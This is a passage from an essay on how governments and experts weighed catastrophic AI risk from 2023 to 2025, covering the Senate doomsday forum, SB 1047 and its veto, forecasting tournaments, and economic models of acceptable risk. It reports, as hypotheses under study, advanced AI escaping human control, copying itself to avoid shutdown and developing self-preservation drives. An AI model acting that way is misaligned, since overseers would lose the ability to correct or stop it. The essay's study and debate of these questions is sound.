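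At Sunak's summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They traced some of this risk to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which had been a specialist concern a year earlier.

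The signatories included the United States and China, probably because the declaration required so little. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, support a research network, develop policies that could differ from country to country, and meet again in 2024. They also endorsed a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. The declaration gives no probability estimate, doesn't mention extinction, and sets no limit on training.

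### Schumer asks for a number

In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the US Senate, held nine private forums at which experts briefed senators on AI. The eighth, on 6 December, dealt with "doomsday scenarios". Its 17 guests included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's head of preparedness, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and a trade union official. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer reminded them of the letter calling for a six-month pause. He wanted to discuss what guardrails, "if any", the country needed, and whether other countries would follow if the United States slowed the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

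He then gave each guest thirty seconds to state a p(doom) and a "p(hope)" for AGI, according to Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023). Sources in the room told the news site Axios that the answers were "all over the place" and that some people declined to answer. One participant called the exercise "kind of surreal". Schumer confirmed that the subject had come up but would not give his own number, Axios reported in *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*.

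Malo Bourgon, the chief executive of MIRI, gave a double-digit figure but told Miller that the exact number hardly mattered. He considered the odds unacceptable whether they were those of a coin flip (50%), two heads in a row (25%) or Russian roulette (about 17%). His indifference makes sense if the decision threshold for the strictest policies is below 17%, but in the invented example in the first section, a treaty is the best choice only at 50%.

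Russell rejected the question, saying that doom was "not a probability, it's a decision problem" because people would decide what happened. This points to an ambiguity in p(doom). The p in the decision rule is the chance of a catastrophe if a government does nothing new, but many people's estimates include a guess about what governments will do. Someone might say 5% because they expect strict regulation, while believing that the risk without it is 40%. A senator who took the 5% as a reason not to regulate would have misunderstood the estimate.

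Several guests answered zero. Russell told Miller that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI, and said it was disappointing how far interests dictated beliefs. The causation could also run the other way, because people who doubt the danger are more willing to work for AI companies or invest in them. This is also only one person's account, and Russell has strong views on the question.

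Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, gave no number either. She classed AGI with other hypothetical dangers, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator. Other critics later went further and argued that such probabilities are too unreliable for policy.

Schumer told reporters that some guests were less alarmed than he had expected. Todd Young, a Republican who helped organise the forums, said there were many gradations between doomsday and no doomsday and wanted a way to measure them, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) called for guardrails against a race to the bottom and federal support for alignment research, but did not propose a pause.

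That afternoon the senators held another forum, on national security. Schumer referred to China eight times in opening remarks of about 450 words, by Miller's count, and most of the technology companies' representatives wanted more government money to speed up military AI. A senator at both forums would have heard that AI might be too dangerous to build quickly, then that the country had to build it faster. The second argument raises the perceived cost, C, of any pause that China does not join.

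### Two statements to the same forum

Bourgon and Omaar also submitted written statements on what each wanted senators to do about the risk. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, argued that AI would soon surpass people at most cognitive tasks and would not stop at the human level, just as chess programs had not. He thought developers could not control such systems because they "grow" them through training without understanding how the results work. He concluded that if anyone built smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment, "the most likely outcome" was human extinction. Developers' ignorance is a good reason to doubt their assurances of safety, but it does not by itself show that extinction is more likely than not.

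In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar accepted that AI might in theory cause an existential disaster through accidents, deliberate misuse, or disruption of the balance between nuclear powers. But she compared talk of "God-like AI" with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. This did not happen, and she thought it would have been wrong to halt physics research because of the possibility.

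The comparison has a weakness. Physicists had a strong independent reason to dismiss the fear, because cosmic rays had been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it, but there is no similar evidence about superhuman AI. Omaar acknowledged that policymakers could not know which experts were right about AGI and would have to deal with the possible risks anyway.

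Her main proposal was an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. It would define AGI, develop tests for it, plan a response, and alert the world if anyone built it. Companies could take part voluntarily. She preferred this to a scientific panel like the one on climate because there was so little AI safety research to assess that a panel might produce a "brittle consensus".

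Bourgon's proposals began with similar steps. He wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the government, which would also keep a registry of advanced chips and fund research into verifying what computing clusters were doing. He also asked for an office to license advanced AI, and for authority to stop development in a national security emergency. He wanted the United States to lead a coalition whose members promised not to build smarter-than-human AI until there was a scientific consensus that it was safe. The coalition would use export controls to keep advanced chips from other countries, and it would make no exceptions for governments or militaries.

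Someone who puts the risk at 1% could support most of Bourgon's early steps, but would need a much higher estimate, or an extreme view of how bad the loss would be, to support the coalition. Omaar's institute would be useful if people had time to respond between the arrival of AGI and any disaster. But Bourgon expected loss of control soon after smarter-than-human AI became possible, so a warning issued once it was built could come too late.

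### The senators hand the question to committees

Later in December, Schumer said a comprehensive bipartisan law would be "exceedingly ambitious", Fortune (2023) reported. In May 2024 he and the three senators who had organised the forums with him, together called the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a roadmap for legislation instead. The roadmap listed the doomsday forum under the milder title "Safeguarding Against AI Risks".

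The four senators noted that there was great uncertainty about AGI and no agreed definition of it. They asked Senate committees to define it, to characterise "both the likelihood of AGI development and the magnitude of the risks", and to use the answers to develop a policy framework. This comes close to an official statement that policy should depend on the size of the risk. It also separates the chance that someone builds AGI from the danger if they do, which a p(doom) combines. But the request, which appeared in the section on national security, had no deadline.

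They were more specific about money, calling for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence. On safety, they encouraged companies to test their models and not to release any that failed to meet industry standards. They also asked committees to consider rules based on what models can do, and to work out when the law should require tests before release.

### What California's bill required

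While Congress studied the question, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, took a bill, SB 1047, through the California legislature. One of the bill's three sponsors was the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a June hearing, quotes both the pause letter and the extinction statement as reasons to act. It also stresses that the bill stopped well short of the proposals that had followed them, since it would not create a licensing system or ban models above a compute threshold.

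The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. The committee estimated that the most advanced models of mid-2024 had used about a tenth of that compute. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", all of which could worry even a legislator whose p(doom) was zero. These included mass casualties from biological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from an AI acting with little human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did them.

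Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan with a testing procedure. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test it, keep the results and add safeguards. It could not release the model if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. After release, the developer had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and have outside auditors check its compliance every year.

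If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million, in addition to any damages. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers and required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who might be training a covered model.

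Wiener changed the bill substantially in August. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reported that some of the changes came from Anthropic. The table compares the bill before and after the changes, drawing partly on *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary by Calvin, one of the sponsors.

| Provision | Before the August amendments | Final version |
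|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty | "Reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid such a risk |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, with a nine-member expert board |
| Civil penalties | Possible without any harm | Only for harm or an imminent threat |
| Statements of compliance | Under penalty of perjury | No penalty of perjury |
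| Safety plans | Sent to the regulator | Published with redactions |
| Yearly outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

The pause letter had called for systems to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". "Reasonable care", the ordinary standard in American negligence law, requires only that a developer act as a sensible person would in the same position. The amendments therefore moved much of the burden of proof away from developers, although the earlier audits and published plans made it easier for outsiders to check developers' work.

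### What the two sides disagreed about

The bill's best-known supporters argued from the size of the danger. In August 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Russell joined the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig in a letter that described severe risks from the next generation of AI and called the bill a bare minimum for effective regulation. Yann LeCun of Meta, who opposed the bill, said the case for it rested on an illusion of existential risk. These scientists did disagree about p, and their positions on the bill matched their estimates.

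Two other prominent opponents, both computer scientists, relied mainly on different arguments. Andrew Ng, who had attended the Senate forum and also thinks fears of extinction are overblown, said the law should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, because a developer cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University supported AI regulation in principle but argued that this bill would hurt universities, small companies and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and modify. She feared that people would stop building on such models if the original developer might have to shut them down.

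The committee's staff replied that the shutdown rule applied only to copies a developer controlled, so it would not reach downloaded models. It was harder to decide who should answer for modified copies. Maginative reported that critics feared developers would be held liable for harmful changes made by others and would stop publishing their models. The final bill transferred responsibility to anyone who gave a model substantial further training, defined as at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million.

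The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had doubted in June that any such threshold could work. OpenAI said that its models' behaviour began to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). According to a leaked estimate, GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. Someone could therefore make a safe model dangerous with far too little training to become responsible for it, and this problem would remain whatever p(doom) one accepted. The final bill excused the original developer only if its model had not materially contributed to the harm.

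OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing mainly that the federal government, not individual states, should make the rules for advanced AI. A year earlier Sam Altman had asked Congress for a licensing agency, a stricter measure than anything in SB 1047, but Congress had not created one. Anthropic, whose chief executive had put the chance of a catastrophe at 10–25%, did not fully support the bill even after it was amended. It wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that the company was not certain of this.

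For Anthropic, so much depended on the bill's cost that a high estimate of the risk did not settle the matter. As an invented example, suppose the bill would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth. At a total cost of $100 million, it would be worthwhile if the chance without the bill was above 0.1%. If it also led developers to stop publishing useful models, raising the total cost to $10 billion, the threshold would be 10%. The Assembly staff called the requirements "not onerous" because the companies already claimed to be doing much the same things, while Li expected damage across the industry. With costs this uncertain, two people who agreed that the risk was 2% could vote differently.

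### Newsom's veto

The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15. Elon Musk supported it, while Nancy Pelosi, a Democratic congresswoman from San Francisco, warned that it would harm innovation, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and did not argue that the risk was too small. He explicitly disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He also rejected the argument that California should leave the matter to Washington, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. These statements were easy to make in a veto message, and lobbying by technology companies may have influenced him more than he said. But the statements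 made it harder for him to oppose a later bill on the ground that the danger was imaginary.

Newsom objected mainly to the bill's threshold. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not anyone used it for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Extending the bill to smaller models would address the first objection but place the same burdens on many more developers. Newsom proposed no alternative threshold and asked only for an approach based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

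Starting in 2027, the bill would have let regulators lower the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have removed the requirement that a model cost more than $100 million to train. Without that change, the law would not have covered cheaper models, however dangerous they were.

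## Attempts to explain the disagreement, and whether the numbers should guide policy

When Chuck Schumer asked for estimates of AI risk at the Senate's "doomsday" forum in December 2023, the answers ranged from zero to double digits. By then, researchers had spent more than a year studying why informed people's estimates differed so much and whether discussion would bring them closer. The researchers learned a lot about what each side believes, but hardly any participants changed their minds. Some critics concluded that governments should ignore the numbers. Economists showed that people who agree on the number can still disagree enormously about whether the risk is worth taking.

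### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. It recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events over a year or two. Participants estimated the chances of disasters, wrote down their reasons and debated them in teams. The institute paid bonuses for persuasive arguments. Because it could not pay for accuracy about the year 2100, it rewarded people for correctly predicting what other participants would forecast.

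The institute counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. These definitions exclude a future in which billions of people survive but machines permanently run the world, an outcome that Ord and Carlsmith would both include in theirs. The table shows the median forecasts.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the relevant field |
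|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The AI experts disagreed with each other more than with the superforecasters. A quarter of them put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.25% or less and another quarter put it at 12% or more, a nearly fiftyfold difference. The two groups' medians differed by a factor of eight.

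Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, so part of the disagreement may have little to do with AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Those participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

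The experts were not a neutral sample. About 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject.

The way the institute asked the question also affected the answers, at least among the public. In a separate survey, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, it was 1 in 15 million. Because the two medians differ by a factor of 750,000, most people plainly did not have an estimate in mind before they were asked. Nobody has shown that experts are equally suggestible, and many of them had settled views before the tournament.

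The participants agreed much more about what to do than about p. The institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats. Both groups gave AI the largest share, even though their estimates of p differed eightfold.

### Looking for evidence that would change minds

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with fewer people and more time, asking 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics to work out together why they disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists had suggested the worried participants, all of whom were experts. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31 hours.

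The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the full report, "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk". During the collaboration, the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many of those who changed their estimates said the discussions were not the reason. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

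The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said such a demonstration would shift their views. The worried group would be somewhat reassured if several more years passed without one. But the institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

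The effect is small partly because a consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. A sceptic at 0.12% can therefore give at most a 6% chance to seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 2%. Forecasters who disagree widely will usually expect their estimates to remain far apart after seeing the evidence.

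The groups also had different cruxes, with the worried participants caring most about progress in making AI follow human intentions and the sceptics about lethal technologies and AI systems actually seeking power. Progress on many ordinary AI abilities and AI's near-term effect on the economy mattered surprisingly little to either group.

Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive tasks by 2100, giving this median probabilities of 88% and 90%. They disagreed about what would follow. The median worried participant thought AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone would be hard even for a very capable machine. The worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans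 arrived.

### Familiarity with the arguments

Surveys reach far more people than an eight-week discussion, though they reveal less about people's reasoning. The largest, published by AI Impacts in January 2024, had responses from 2,778 published AI researchers. About 38% of them put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 10% or more, compared with 48% in the 2022 survey. The later survey covered more conferences, so the drop may reflect a different mix of researchers.

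Severin Field's 2025 paper, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, surveyed the beliefs behind such answers. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". At least a fifth must have agreed with both, which is consistent if they thought the risks were real but smaller than people generally claim.

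Field found that the answers clustered into two views. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think future systems would have no goals of their own and that humans could always turn them off. People who saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and wanted to build human-level AI more slowly.

The second group knew more of the vocabulary of AI safety. About 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to stay switched on and gain resources. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought humans could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

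This explanation is only partly convincing. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, so knowledge of the concept accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. People who already fear AI are also more likely to read about its dangers. The sceptics in the institute's collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and barely changed their views.

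Field also tested whether reading an argument changed respondents' concern. Respondents read a passage by Stuart Russell, one of two other warnings about technology, or a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Their concern rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. Only 87 people reached this part, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

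### Whether a good record shows whom to believe

If argument cannot settle the disagreement, an official might reasonably listen to whoever has been right before. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with those answers.

Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. AI achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and experts 24.6%. The experts look better on these four questions, but over all 38, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally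 accurate. Neither group's individual forecasters did better than a formula that continued existing trends.

Accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no correlation with a person's estimates of existential risk, so forecasters' records give an official little help in choosing between 0.38% and 3%.

Faster progress should still have moved the superforecasters somewhat. In a follow-up question during the tournament, they raised their median for extinction by 2100 from about 0.2% to 1%, assuming human-level or economically transformative AI arrives by 2070. That large increase would still leave them well below the experts. Growiec and Prettner cite the forecasting site Metaculus, where the mean estimate of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. Such forecasts may be too low, because forecasters will not lose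 points for wrongly predicting survival.

### The case for ignoring the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), arguing that governments should not use these estimates at all. They accept that anyone may make such forecasts, and that companies may find them useful. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and they do not think a forecaster's hunch provides one. They consider three ways a forecaster might do better.

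An estimate can come from past cases, as when car insurers predict a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. AI has never caused human extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor see little use in the substitutes that forecasters propose, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution. None of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligence, or whether people would lose control of it. The institute's collaboration supports this point. One group had started from a history of slow change and the other from the extinction of mammals, and no fact about AI determined which they should use.

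An estimate can also come from a theory. Astronomers can put a probability on a catastrophic asteroid impact, although no human has seen one, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls with size. Data from nuclear tests helps them calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and destroy agriculture. AI risk depends on future inventions and on how governments respond, and there is no accepted model of either.

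That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, backed by a record of success, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no such record can be long enough. Suppose one forecaster always reports the true probability of an event, and a second does the same but never goes below 1%. The second will exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet showing reliably that the first is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring method, and about a trillion under another.

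They also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty on forecasters who assign zero probability to something that happens, which encourages uncertain forecasters to report the upper end of their range.

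The last of these points is weaker than it looks. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report about 0.5%, the average of the two. That is close to the upper figure, but it is also the correct p to use in the decision rule. Selection effects are a better reason to distrust high estimates, though they could also explain low ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but they reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. They also see a role for forecasts of measurable progress, such as benchmark scores or economic effects. The resolved tournament questions suggest that people are bad at those forecasts too, but they can at least be checked against what happens.

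### What officials can do without an agreed number

Molly Hickman, who worked for Metaculus and had earlier worked for the Forecasting Research Institute, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that nobody can avoid making an estimate. Her main argument is that people who decline to give numbers still rely on some picture of the future. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI would raise the risk, and they want policies that suit a range of estimates. Hickman asks how much the risk would rise and what range they mean.

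The same point follows from the decision rule. A government that rejects a pause because the risk seems too small has treated p as lower than C/(rL), even if no official wrote down a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor can partly escape this because they think r is negative, in which case no value of p would justify the policy. But their claim about r concerns the same unprecedented events. A reader commenting on their essay asked how anyone who finds the forecasts so unreliable can be confident that restrictions would make matters worse.

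Hickman also argues that numbers make disagreements easier to examine. In Hickman's example, a sceptic puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. The sceptic also thinks there is a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. These figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already implies an estimate of at least one in 100,000. The mistake supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about how well people handle tiny probabilities. It also supports Hickman, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had said only "very unlikely".

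Governments could also get around the dispute by choosing measures that are worthwhile at every estimate in it, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Few measures pass this test on extinction risk alone. In the invented example from the first section, even reporting rules are worthwhile only if the risk is above 0.5%, and the sceptical group's final median was 0.12%. A government that shared the sceptics' view would need another reason to adopt them, such as finding security flaws. If the worried group is right, keeping to such measures also gives up much of the possible benefit. At a risk of 20%, the reporting rules in that example have a net benefit of about 2, compared with 15 for the pause.

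Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University would keep expert judgement but stop reducing it to one number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) gives the example of someone who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The person knows that at least one of the six sides has a star, so Lohn sets their "belief" in rolling a star at about 17%. Up to four sides could have one, so its "plausibility" is about 67%. Asked for a single probability, the person might say 33%, because one of the three sides they have seen has a star, but that answer doesn't show how much they don't know.

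Two experts can both estimate a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe while having very different amounts of evidence. One might have evidence worth 25% for a catastrophe and 75% against it. The other might have evidence worth 0.1% for it and 0.3% against, with ignorance making up the remaining 99.6%. Both arrive at 25% because a quarter of each expert's evidence points to a catastrophe. Lohn proposes that officials also ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

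The answers would help an official decide whether to pay for research, which is far more valuable to someone who is 99.6% ignorant. They would not be enough to decide whether to pause in the meantime, because someone would still have to choose how much weight to give a plausible disaster with little direct evidence behind it, and Lohn's method does not specify that weight.

### How much risk is growth worth?

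Agreeing on the probability of catastrophe would not settle what a government should do. The economist Charles Jones described AI in 2024 as a gamble that either makes everyone much richer or kills them all. Whether to take it depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Enough growth can compensate for a large risk of extinction if people always gain noticeably from becoming richer. But if those gains shrink towards nothing, Jones found, "life becomes increasingly valuable" and the gamble looks much worse.

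Growiec and Prettner use the same trade-off. They compare a world without transformative AI, where consumption grows by 1.75% a year, with one where AI raises growth to 30% but might cause extinction at once. If W₀ is the total value of the slow-growing future and W₁ the value of the fast-growing one, the gamble is worth taking when

(1 − p) × W₁ > W₀,

so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − W₀/W₁. They discount the future by 3% a year and measure the value of consumption C with a standard formula,

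u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ),

which becomes the logarithm of C when θ is 1. The number θ describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When θ is 1 or less, well-being can rise without limit. When it is above 1, well-being has a ceiling, however rich people become.

The highest acceptable risk falls from about 45% when θ is 1 to 0.28% when it is 1.5 and 0.001% when it is 2. Growiec and Prettner prefer a value above 1, which they say most studies of individual behaviour support. They conclude that a benevolent planner would build transformative AI only if it were almost completely safe.

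Their figures also depend on how well off people are today. C is measured relative to the subsistence level, at which life has zero value in the model, and the published results imply that current consumption is about 47,000 times that level. At θ = 1.5, people who consume that much already have 99.5% of the highest possible well-being, so AI can add almost nothing and almost no risk is acceptable. The last column of the table applies the same formulas to people who consume 100 times the subsistence level, which seems to describe life in a rich country more naturally.

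| θ | Share of maximum well-being already reached | Highest acceptable risk, as published | Highest acceptable risk at 100 times subsistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No maximum | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 99.5% | 0.28% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 99.998% | 0.001% | 0.5% |

These cut-offs range from 0.001% to 64%, a much wider spread than the gap between the institute's sceptical and worried groups. Someone who puts the risk at 3%, like the median AI expert in the tournament, would take the gamble in three of the six cases and refuse it in the rest.

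Jones also considered AI that cures diseases, which would favour taking the gamble because a longer life remains valuable to people who have all the consumption they want. The danger of later extinction would weigh against it. If AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, Growiec and Prettner's planner with θ = 1.5 would accept AI only if extinction were at least 196 years away.

All these cut-offs apply to a choice between building transformative AI now and never building it. A pause sacrifices much less, because it delays growth rather than preventing it. With θ = 1, the most permissive row of the table, and the published level of consumption, the same formulas imply that a pause of about eight years is worthwhile if it removes an immediate 10% risk of extinction. If it removes only a tenth of that risk, the longest worthwhile pause is about eleven months. So even a planner who would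 accept a 45% risk could support the six-month pause proposed in March 2023, if it would have removed a tenth of a 10% risk.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate what people should pay for safety. With θ = 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to avoid an immediate 10% risk. This is less extreme than it sounds, because at 30% growth consumption increases eightfold in about seven years, so the sacrifice amounts to staying seven years behind. They also claim, less convincingly, that the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption a year even at Yann LeCun's very low estimate of the risk. Their calculation assumes that AI has already taken over and then has about a 2% chance of causing extinction, whereas they list LeCun's overall estimate as below 0.01%.

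### Facts, values and the burden of proof

Some of these disagreements are about facts that nobody can check yet, such as whether AI will develop dangerous goals and whether society will respond in time. How much growth AI would bring is also a factual question, and people who expect more growth can justify accepting more risk. If AI raised growth to only 5% a year rather than 30%, Growiec and Prettner's highest acceptable risk at θ = 1 would fall from 45% to 9%.

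Other disagreements would remain even if everyone knew what would happen. Economists can estimate θ from how people save and insure themselves, but applying that estimate to humanity's survival requires a moral judgement. Growiec and Prettner point out that extinction, unlike an individual's death, leaves no children or neighbours behind, so people may reasonably be more cautious about it. They also note that the decision may fall to a few political leaders and company heads, who seem unusually willing to take risks.

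Narayanan and Kapoor make a value judgement of this kind when they argue that people who want to restrict AI must justify their probabilities, and that people who oppose restrictions have no equal duty. The Future of Life Institute had put the burden on developers in its March 2023 letter. More accurate forecasts would not settle this disagreement, which is about whether a government wrongs people more by restricting them without proof or by letting a company endanger them without proof.

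How much the distant future matters is also partly a moral question, and the answer affects what the institute's forecasts imply. For a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years, which included a major fall in population and very low well-being, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the worried group 40%. Many sceptics regarded even their own low estimates for this century as worryingly high. Someone who cares as much about people in 2500 as about people today could accept all the sceptics' forecasts and still consider AI a grave danger, though one that leaves more time to deal with it.

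## Official dismissal and the call for a ban on superintelligence, 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. For the rest of the year, the federal government treated AI mainly as a race to win. Campaigners who had asked for a six-month pause in 2023 began asking for a ban, and neither they nor the government based their case on an estimate of the risk.

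### Washington turns to opportunity

Trump cancelled Biden's order on AI along with 77 other actions, including some on vaccination, oil drilling and sanctions. In the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), he accused the previous administration of "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" but gave no separate reason for dropping the AI order. Three days later he signed a replacement, the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which uses the word "safe" only once, in the title of Biden's order. The new order made "global AI dominance" the national policy and told officials to find and undo anything done under Biden's order that stood in the way.

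Companies therefore no longer had to tell the government about their largest training runs. Reporting was one of the least burdensome measures anyone had proposed, and was worthwhile even at a fairly low estimate of the risk. But Trump's decision is poor evidence that officials' estimate was even lower, because Biden's order also covered discrimination, immigration and workers' rights, and neither of Trump's documents states a position on catastrophic risk.

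Vice President JD Vance explained the new approach on 11 February at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley meeting. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago" (Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025). He argued that restricting AI now would unfairly help established companies and paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. In his best-known line, he said nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety" (Washington Times, 2025). Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, noted approvingly that Vance also said safety concerns would not all "go out the window".

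Vance's argument concerned C, the cost of restrictions, and did not address p. Andrew Ng, who had opposed California's bill, welcomed the speech in *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”*, arguing that AI is not inherently unsafe and that what matters is using it responsibly. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, which about 60 countries, including China, endorsed. Britain complained in part that the declaration did too little on national security.

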